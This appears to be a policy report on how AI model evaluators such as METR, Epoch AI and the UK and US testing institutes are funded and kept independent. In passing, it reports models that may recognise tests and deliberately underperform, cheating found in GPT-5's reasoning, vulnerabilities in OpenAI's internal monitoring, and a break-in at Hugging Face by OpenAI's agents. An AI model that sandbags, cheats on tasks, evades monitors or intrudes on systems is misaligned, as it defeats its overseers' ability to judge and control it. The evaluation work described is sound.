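METR failed to notice the theft partly because it often uses huge numbers of tokens itself. It also wasn't paying, so its budget didn't cap its usage, and it couldn't set a limit on the key. At the thief's rate, a year's usage would be worth $10.4 million, more than two-thirds of what 50 staff would cost, though METR's own usage may be much lower or higher.

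The next table describes a hypothetical evaluator. The first row assumes that it runs the hacking assessment from the earlier budget, which used 8.2 billion tokens at $4.25 per million, nine times a year, the number of model evaluations METR lists for 2025. The second row adds ten month-long tasks to each assessment. The third assumes that every employee uses 20 million tokens a day for research and programming, 230 days a year.

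| Use | Calculation | Cost per year | Share of payroll, 8 staff | Share of payroll, 50 staff |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard assessments | 9 × $34,850 | $313,650 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Month-long tasks | 9 × $170,000 | $1,530,000 | 63.8% | 10.2% |
| Everyday work | 230 days × 20 million tokens × $4.25 per million | $19,550 per person | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Excluding the month-long tasks, the free usage would be worth about $470,000 a year to the evaluator with eight staff and $1.3 million to the one with 50. Including those tasks would raise the value to $2.0 million (83% of payroll) for the smaller evaluator and $2.8 million (19%) for the larger. METR could pay $2.8 million out of the $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026. The smaller evaluator would have to nearly double its budget or give up the longest tasks, which matter most for new models.

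An evaluator that had to pay for tokens would use fewer of them, so the list price of its free tokens overstates what it would spend. But testing a model with a lower token limit can make it look safer than it is, so a developer that stopped giving free tokens might get a more reassuring report.

### Access that money can't replace

Anyone with a credit card can replace an ordinary API key for a public model. METR also holds more sensitive keys, which give access to unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, or a model's hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, which the developer doesn't show to customers.

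An evaluator needs to see a model's reasoning to judge whether the model is doing its best. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told 80,000 Hours that a model which writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers could recognise one of METR's tests and decide to downplay its abilities. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI review of the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. An ordinary customer would not have had access to the reasoning or the checklist answers.

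METR can test some models without the developer's help. Three of its nine evaluations in 2025 covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and the companies were not involved. METR could do this because anyone can download those models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers.

Embedded evaluators need even more from the developer, and donors cannot provide it. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code.

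### Losing access without notice

A developer can revoke an API key in seconds. METR's terms for receiving tokens don't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether any developer has promised to warn METR before cutting it off. Even an agreement may not help much, as SecureBio found when it got four days with Astra instead of five.

A developer can also reduce access without ending it. UA.News reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic presumably decides who moves between tiers, so SecureBio has a reason to hope for promotion and METR to fear demotion.

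An evaluator that takes no fees may still lose money if it loses access. Suppose Alder, the imaginary evaluator, gets all its funding from donations of $2.4 million a year, and donors give half of that because Alder can test unreleased models. If a harsh report raised Alder's chance of losing this access by 40 percentage points, its expected donations for the year would fall by 0.4 × $1.2 million, or $480,000. That is more than twice the $200,000 it stood to lose as a paid contractor. Real donors might instead reward an evaluator for its courage in publishing a harsh report, but Alder couldn't count on that.

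The public may never learn that an evaluator has lost access. METR (2026) says that when it works on a nonpublic model, only the researchers directly involved know about the work or who developed the model, which they refer to by a codename. Developers would be unlikely to share secrets without such rules, but if a developer pulled out of an unannounced assessment, most of METR's staff might not know.

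If developers could see the draft findings and withdraw without any mention of it, a report comparing several of them would be especially misleading. Readers might take it as a picture of the whole industry, even though the companies with the worst results had left.

### Has METR gone easy on developers?

METR has publicly criticised companies whose support it relies on. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research and development. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

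OpenAI's case is similar. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. METR published this account in October, and OpenAI announced its agreement with METR the following month.

These cases are good evidence that a developer will tolerate some criticism. But both companies had just promised the public more outside scrutiny, and dropping the best-known evaluator would have embarrassed them. A new evaluator with eight staff couldn't rely on this protection. METR's published criticism also can't show whether METR ever chose not to press a question in order to protect its relationship with a developer.

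METR showed its security update to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording after they commented. This is one small sign that it takes developers' wishes into account. The changes may well have been harmless, but companies would probably care more about the wording of a report on their models than about an update on METR's own security.

### Reducing the dependence

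The easiest improvement would be for evaluators to disclose how much free usage they receive. METR says it gets free tokens but not how many. Since the theft, it has added spending alerts where it can, so it can presumably measure much of its usage. If each report gave the number of tokens and their value at list price, readers could see whether the free usage was worth 2% or 60% of the evaluator's payroll. However, unreleased models often have no list price, and disclosure wouldn't make the evaluator any less worried about losing access to them.

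Developers could also promise credits in advance, perhaps for two years, with no right to cancel. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without immediately losing its tokens, though it might still worry about renewal. The promise should be for a number of tokens instead of a dollar amount, because newer models can cost far more. The average token in the worked budget costs five times as much as with Opus 4.6, so a fixed dollar amount would pay for only a fifth as much testing. The promise should also cover future models, since an evaluator has little use for credits that only work on old ones.

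Public compute, meaning computers that a government lends to researchers, would be of limited help, because researchers can run a model on it only if they have the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers rarely share the weights of their best models, and models that anyone can download are often cheap to test already, as AISI's hacking attempts showed. Public compute would be more useful for repeating other people's tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made the related point that reproducing a test may require access to the weights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

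Buying usage at list price would remove the dependence on free tokens. But a customer normally gets the public version of a model, with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. The evaluator's donors would also be paying a developer for the chance to check its product. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to buy tokens for everyday work and accept free ones only for testing the developer that supplies them. In the illustration, this would cost $19,550 per employee, which even a small evaluator could probably afford. Developers would also stop subsidising research and programming unrelated to assessing their models, which is the arrangement that is hardest to justify.

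Access to unreleased models needs a different kind of protection. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so Apollo could presumably tell the public if OpenAI reduced its access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes a protocol for resolving disputes. METR can say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified, although EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive. Every evaluator should at least have the right to announce that a developer has ended its access. This would put almost no burden on an honest developer and make quiet retaliation much harder.

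A developer could still decide to drop an evaluator and accept some bad publicity, unless a law required it to keep the evaluator on. Philanthropists can already provide funding, but only a government could guarantee access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do about the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

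## What does reliance on a few philanthropists do to evaluators?

A grant lets an evaluator investigate a developer without pleasing it as a client. But a few donors supply much of the money, so an evaluator may come to depend on those donors' interests and the value of their investments. Some donors have also owned shares in the developers that evaluators test, which led to a public dispute about METR in September 2026.

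### Who gives the money

Epoch AI publishes an unusually clear record of its donors, listing donations of $70,000 or more since 2022, nearly all with amounts and dates. Nine of them, worth $47.8 million, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The other donations with known amounts total $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the money. That share leaves out smaller gifts, paid contracts and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unknown size.

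Coefficient Giving gets most of the money it distributes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving granted Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025.

METR appears to have a wider range of donors. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the group raised about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a nonprofit research institution, of which about $17 million was for METR. METR now also lists as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, individuals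 from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled funds. The list gives no amounts and mentions "many others", so readers can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---:|---|
| METR | Audacious Project | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| METR | Several donors | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36.6 million | November 2025 |
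| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million in nine grants, including $22.7 million in October 2026 | June 2022 to October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Other listed donors | At least $2.2 million | March 2023 to October 2026 |

The $71 million committed to METR would cover nearly five years of payroll at the earlier estimate of $15 million a year. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the figure to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That is misleading because donors may have committed the money for several years of work.

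#### Money from developers' employees

METR's *Why donate?* sets out a ban on gifts made by developers' employees or at their direction. The ban replaced a looser rule. Barnes wrote in an earlier post that METR would accept gifts from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Epoch AI, which accepts contracts from developers, doesn't mention a rule about employees' gifts on its funding page.

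METR's current rule, as published, has some gaps. It doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares. An employee could also give to a grantmaker that independently chooses which evaluators to support, and the resulting grant would not obviously be made at the employee's direction.

This indirect route may soon carry a lot of money. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that people expect Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for new philanthropy from the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI.

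### How donors affect an evaluator's work

Donors influence which risks evaluators study, even if they never ask to see a draft. Some of Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI are for specific projects, such as $2.7 million to track data centres, but most of the money is general support that Epoch AI can spend as it chooses. Even when giving general support, though, a donor picks an organisation whose interests it shares. Founders Pledge, for example, justifies its AI grants by citing cyberwarfare, biological weapons and loss of human oversight, so an evaluator that wanted to study privacy would probably need a different donor.

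Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, shows how much one donor's preferences can matter. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving and advises the foundation on grants, announced in a forum comment that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Neither subject is model testing, but a donor could exclude a type of test in the same way. In a discussion started by lukeprog, one participant argued that such an important funder should disclose what it won't support so that others can fill the gap.

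Donors may also prefer certain findings. Someone who gives money because they think AI is dangerous might lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding models harmless. That would encourage the evaluator to raise false alarms, whereas a developer's fee encourages leniency. False alarms are probably easier to catch than leniency, because the developer can test the model itself and has a strong reason to show that the evaluator was wrong.

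#### When the money stops

Even a loyal donor may give very different amounts from one grant to the next. Coefficient Giving's main grants to Epoch AI were $6.9 million in April 2023, $4.1 million in April 2024, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second was 40% smaller than the first, though the grants may have covered periods of different lengths. An evaluator with this sort of income would still have to be careful about hiring permanent staff.

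A donor can also collapse. In July 2022, the FTX Foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team. The foundation was the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Four months later, FTX went bankrupt because he had been stealing its customers' money. According to Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF*, METR returned the donation in 2024, explaining that the money "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors".

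The concentration of funding found in the system cards suggests that many evaluators share a donor, so several could lose money at once if that donor cut back. If Coefficient Giving halved its spending on AI, Epoch AI and Redwood would both need new donors and would probably approach the same ones.

#### Fortunes made from AI

Evaluators' income may soon depend more on the value of AI companies. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates that this would be worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. At the May valuation of $965 billion, the same shares would bring the total to about $96 billion. If Anthropic's valuation fell, the value of the pledges would fall in proportion.

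TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when the case for scrutiny became stronger. Whether the case would be stronger depends on why the shares fell. If investors lost confidence after a serious accident, evaluators would have more to investigate, but if models had stopped improving, there would be less need for new tests.

Epoch AI takes on some of this risk itself by investing part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge against AI advancing quickly, but if share prices fell, Epoch AI would lose money, possibly at the same time as its donors.

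### The dispute over Anthropic shares

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures was the main funder of a network that included METR. He argued that METR therefore couldn't afford to harm Anthropic and was effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". He also accused the same donors of funding the Tarbell Center, a journalism nonprofit, to spread fears that METR would then be paid to address.

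Some parts of this account are much better documented than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirmed it |
| The shares are worth more than $7 billion | An estimate that multiplies the top of Forbes' range, 0.8% of Anthropic, by the $965 billion valuation |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | An inference; its latest available tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic |
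| Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI, Redwood and Tarbell | Published grants |
| Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving funds METR | Protos says so but cites no grant; METR's incomplete donor list names neither |
| METR has softened its findings to protect the shares | An inference from its supposed incentives |

The link between Good Ventures and METR is the weakest. Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center in 2022, before METR separated from it, but this past connection doesn't show who funds METR today. Bass's concern about shares applies more clearly to Epoch AI and Redwood, whose grants from Coefficient Giving are public. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025.

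#### The replies

METR has said publicly that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to Protos, METR also states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". These statements answer the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but not the claim that METR's donors profit from Anthropic. METR could answer the second claim much better by publishing how much each large donor gives.

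Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Berger wrote that the shares didn't literally go to Coefficient Giving, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's founding partner and acts on its recommendations, which makes the legal separation less important. Less than two weeks earlier, Berger had told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

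Moskovitz's point about personal benefit is sound, because he can't spend the foundation's money on himself. But when the shares a foundation holds rise in value, it can do more of what its founders care about, and people who give away billions presumably care about that a great deal.

#### How strong is the incentive?

Even an evaluator that did depend on such a foundation would have little to gain by protecting the share price. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, $7 billion of it in one developer's shares, and gives away 10% of its assets a year, including $1.2 million to Alder, the imaginary evaluator. If a harsh report from Alder lowered the developer's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $70 million, or 0.7% of its assets. If it then cut every grant by the same proportion, Alder would lose $8,400 a year.

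Alder has more reason to worry about how the foundation might react. If the report made the foundation five percentage points less likely to renew its grant, Alder would lose $60,000 in expected income. The foundation would also have a strong financial reason to be annoyed, since a $70 million loss is far larger than its grant to Alder. Bass is therefore right to worry about donors who own shares, but he is wrong about where the incentive comes from. There is no public sign that any donor has asked METR to soften a report.

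The same shares could make a donor welcome harsh reports on other developers. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, while Redwood had a grant from Coefficient Giving. An embarrassing report on OpenAI might help Anthropic. This possible conflict doesn't cast much doubt on the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI brought Redwood in and two of the three investigators came from METR.

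### Bak-Coleman's criticism

A broader objection applies regardless of the size of any one grant. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the connections among AI companies, billionaires, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. In the pattern he describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators that call themselves independent, and staff move freely among these organizations.

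Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". He expects critics to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but argues that the arrangement as a whole can still make the public lose trust in evaluators.

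The comparison is useful but slightly unfair, because an oil company that funds a charity can stop paying when it dislikes the charity's work, while Anthropic can't withdraw shares that Moskovitz's foundation already owns. A closer comparison would be a foundation that holds shares in a drug company and funds research on the safety of that company's drugs. Many people would still want to know about the shares, but they might not dismiss the research.

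The map also shows which connections exist but not how strong they are. A donor that provides 1% of an evaluator's budget and one that provides 96% both count as a connection, although the second has far more power over the evaluator. METR's test is about the full details, which would have to include the amounts.

Bak-Coleman's argument about public trust is stronger, because an evaluator can do accurate work and still have little influence if the officials who should act on it doubt the evaluator's independence. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety and benchmarking groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. Curi also notes that one lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to a man who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. David Sacks, a former White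 House AI adviser, told Amodei to "stop pretending METR is independent".

### What grants do well

A donor usually funds years of work and has no product that would benefit from a favourable report, so it has much less reason than a developer to object to any one finding. METR did not need a paying client for its Hugging Face investigation or its tests of Chinese models, whereas a commercial evaluator would have had to find one for each.

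Grants also pay for work that no single client would buy. Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits this role because government moves more slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He added that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that regulators could later hire people trained with philanthropic funding. Berger runs a large grantmaker, so he can be expected to favor grants, but Redwood and METR were ready to investigate when OpenAI needed them.

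An evaluator probably has better incentives when it is funded by a donor with no shares in any developer than when it is paid by the developer it tests. A grant from a donor with large holdings in developers is harder to judge, but it still has an advantage over a fee, because the donor has many other interests and the developer can't cancel the money.

### Reducing the dependence

Capping any one donor's share of the budget is the most direct remedy, but it can leave the evaluator with less money. If Epoch AI had capped each donor at half of the donations it lists, Coefficient Giving could have given at most $2.2 million, the same as all the other donors together, and the total would have been $4.4 million instead of $50 million. A cap is more practical for an organisation that already has many donors, as METR seems to. It should also count related donors together, or one family could stay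 under the cap by giving through both a foundation and a pooled fund.

A narrower cap could apply only to donors with substantial holdings in frontier developers. METR's old 50% limit on employees' gifts worked on a similar principle, but that percentage is too high for this purpose. An evaluator that gets 49% of its money from people with shares in Anthropic would find it very hard to do without them.

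#### Endowments and longer grants

An endowment, a fund that an evaluator invests and lives off, would protect the evaluator from donors' later opinions, but it would be very expensive. An evaluator that spent 4% of its endowment each year would need $375 million to cover METR's estimated payroll of $15 million, or $60 million to support eight staff. At that rate, METR's entire $71 million would support only about nine people.

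The fund's investments could also create a conflict of interest. Amazon holds Anthropic securities worth about $190 billion, according to Protos, so an ordinary stock market fund that includes Amazon would give the evaluator a small stake in Anthropic. The evaluator could avoid this by buying government bonds instead, but would probably earn lower returns.

Longer grants would provide some of the same protection for much less money. A donor could commit to five years at a time and promise one more year of funding if it decides not to renew. For Alder, that last year would cost $1.2 million and give it time to find another donor. Alder might still soften a report to please the donor, but it wouldn't risk having to close a few months after publishing a harsh one.

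#### Disclosure of holdings

Disclosure is the easiest improvement, and evaluators could start immediately. Bak-Coleman objects that the AEF-1 standard lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could ask every donor that provides more than 5% of its budget whether it owns shares in a frontier developer, and publish the size of any holding as a range. It could also list the amount and date of each large donor's grants, as Epoch AI does.

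Tax filings are a poor substitute for voluntary disclosure. Good Ventures' filing names hundreds of public stocks but groups private companies into general categories, so outsiders had to estimate its Anthropic stake from press reports. If the foundation published the size of the stake and METR published its largest donors, people could settle much of the September dispute with arithmetic.

Selling the shares would remove a donor's reason to care about the share price, which disclosure wouldn't do. Private shares are hard to sell, though a stock market listing would make this much easier. A foundation that expects Anthropic to keep growing might be reluctant to sell, because it would be giving up future money for causes such as malaria nets and AI testing.

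## How secure are government testing budgets?

The UK has planned its testing budget until 2030, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on a yearly vote in Congress. But a government can also change the work without changing the budget. In June 2026, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, although its funding stayed the same.

| Institute | Latest yearly budget | Staff | Funding period |
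|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | £60 million | More than three times CAISI's | Until March 2030 |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Not listed separately in the federal budget request | One year |
| EU AI Office | Unclear for model testing | Unclear for model testing | Seven-year limits, yearly budgets |

### The UK's settlement

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If inflation runs at 2%, AISI will be able to buy about 16% less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. Over the same period, DSIT plans to more than double the budget of ARIA, an agency that funds ambitious research, so the cut to AISI wasn't simply due to a lack of money.

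DSIT describes AISI's funding as enough "to maintain current operations". But the same operations will probably cost more each year, because testing newer models requires longer tasks and more expensive human comparisons.

The four-year plan is still valuable. *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), by CaSE, a group that campaigns for research funding, welcomes it as the first multi-year budget since 2022 and says it makes planning easier. For example, AISI can start building a simulated network that will take a year to finish.

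The plan doesn't guarantee AISI's funding. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from programmes that underspend or don't deliver the expected outcomes. It also has to ask Parliament for its money every year, and it can revise the amount partway through the year. Ministers could therefore cut AISI's budget within months. A new government could also drop the plan after the next general election, which is due by August 2029.

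Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) claims that political support for AISI has already weakened. The charity gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge was explaining its own grant, so it had a reason to stress the danger to AISI. If its claim is right, AISI's public funding depends partly on private donors paying people to argue for it.

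### The American budget

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress funds it through appropriations, which usually cover one fiscal year, from October to September. For fiscal 2026, the statement accompanying the appropriations law called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole, but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ.

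CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. METR raised commitments of almost five times that total in six months.

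Transformer puts the funding of the UK's AISI at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts it at about eight times. The difference seems to come mostly from whether the loan is counted.

#### What the president can change

The president proposes a budget, but Congress can ignore it. In NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the administration requested $831.9 million for all of NIST, a cut of about $628 million, but Congress approved $1.85 billion.

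For fiscal 2027, the administration again wants to cut NIST's budget by more than half, but it wants to increase CAISI's. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million. NIST currently has 93 posts for all its AI work, and the submission doesn't show how many are at CAISI.

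CAISI may have to wait for this money. Fiscal 2027 began in October without a budget, and Congress passed a stopgap that keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, as the law firm Akin explains in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). By early December, the White House was preparing for an extension to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If CAISI got its increase then, it would have six months to spend a full year's funding and fill 34 posts.

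Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) warns that agencies may slow hiring under a stopgap funding bill. If Congress passes no funding by the deadline, agencies have to send some employees home. CAISI might then have to interrupt a test just before the developer releases the model.

A bill that would write CAISI into law provides for $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but if it passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

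### How the American institute's work changed

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

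In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a new emphasis on American competitiveness and on threats from foreign AI, such as hidden backdoors. But CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Two sources told Transformer in 2026 that the center was still testing frontier models as it always had.

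The new remit is more visible in CAISI's priorities. NIST (2026) lists five:

- adoption of AI in the American economy
- adoption of American AI abroad
- competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Testing whether an American model is dangerous could come under secure deployment, but it is no longer the obvious purpose of the institute.

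#### The end of public reports

The larger change came in June 2026. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House also had CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI kept testing models for the government but still wasn't publishing assessments in November.

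In its budget request, NIST measures CAISI's performance by the number of reports it publishes. NIST promised eight reports in 2027 with the requested increase and four without it. This was already a weak measure, since a shallow report on a harmless model counts as much as a thorough report on a dangerous one. CAISI may now be unable to meet either target, whatever its budget.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

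In September, President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear the White House will suppress or soften the center's findings.

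### The European Union

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, and it is unclear how much of the office's budget or staff goes to testing frontier models. The EU sets spending limits for seven years at a time, and the current period ends in 2027. The European Parliament and national governments agree on a budget each year within those limits. This arrangement makes a sudden cut less likely than in the United States, though the Commission can still move staff between tasks.

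The AI Office also has a legal duty to enforce the EU's AI Act. Founders Pledge calls it the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, which it gained in August 2026. It would be harder for the Commission to abandon this work than for the White House to redirect CAISI, but the legal duty doesn't guarantee that the office will have enough staff.

According to Founders Pledge, the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its standards on manipulation (a model's ability to persuade people towards harmful ends). The charity therefore gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two nonprofits that are developing or running tests for the AI Office. Such grants are a cheap way to help an understaffed regulator, but they also let a donor influence which duties the regulator can carry out first.

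### Pressures on a public evaluator

#### Pay

Even a larger budget may not let a government institute match developers' salaries. In NIST's plan for the 34 new posts, a senior AI research scientist would earn $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the necessary experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government. This might work, but recruits who expect to return to a developer would have a reason to avoid upsetting it.

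CAISI has attracted some very strong people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on aligning models. But an institute that relies on experts who accept lower pay for the sake of the work could lose them quickly if it can't publish or influence decisions.

#### Bad news about American models

The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, and in its budget request for CAISI, NIST promises to advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Such a department would not welcome a report that an American model is dangerous or that a Chinese one is better.

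If CAISI's managers think a harsh report would lower their chance of getting the $16 million increase by 10 percentage points, they would expect it to cost CAISI $1.6 million, eight times what Alder, the imaginary evaluator, stood to lose. However, nobody at CAISI would lose their salary, because much of the increase would pay for new posts and outside contracts. A director may worry more about being the next to lose the job than about losing the increase.

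The officials behind the ban on publication wanted national security to play a larger role in testing, and OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, so a wish to protect American companies doesn't fully explain the ban. A government may also welcome bad news about a company it dislikes. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. Political pressure could therefore make a public evaluator too harsh on one developer and too lenient on another.

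#### Access

Neither AISI nor CAISI can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The June executive order provides for developers to give agencies up to 30 days of early access. That maximum is slightly longer than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary, but the actual access period could be much shorter.

Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that AISI's extra money and staff are producing results. But developers write the system cards, and CAISI may have reported problems that the developers left out or the government kept secret.

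### Public money spent through others

Governments can partly avoid their own pay limits by hiring outside organisations. NIST's plan for the $16 million increase includes about $5.1 million for research contracts and other outside services, roughly as much as it would spend on pay and benefits for the new staff.

The EU pays METR to advise the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR doesn't publish the value of this contract or of AISI's donations. But most of its money comes from elsewhere, so it could probably cope if a government disliked a report and stopped paying.

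AISI also funds research through a £5 million Challenge Fund. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the maximum grant as £200,000, which would cover almost all of the imaginary $273,000 assessment. A small evaluator could easily come to depend on a few such grants, and AISI would then have the same power over it as a large philanthropist would.

#### The Scale AI agreement

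In February 2025, the US institute announced a different arrangement with Scale AI, which mainly provides AI training data. FedScoop describes Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf. The two would together design tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

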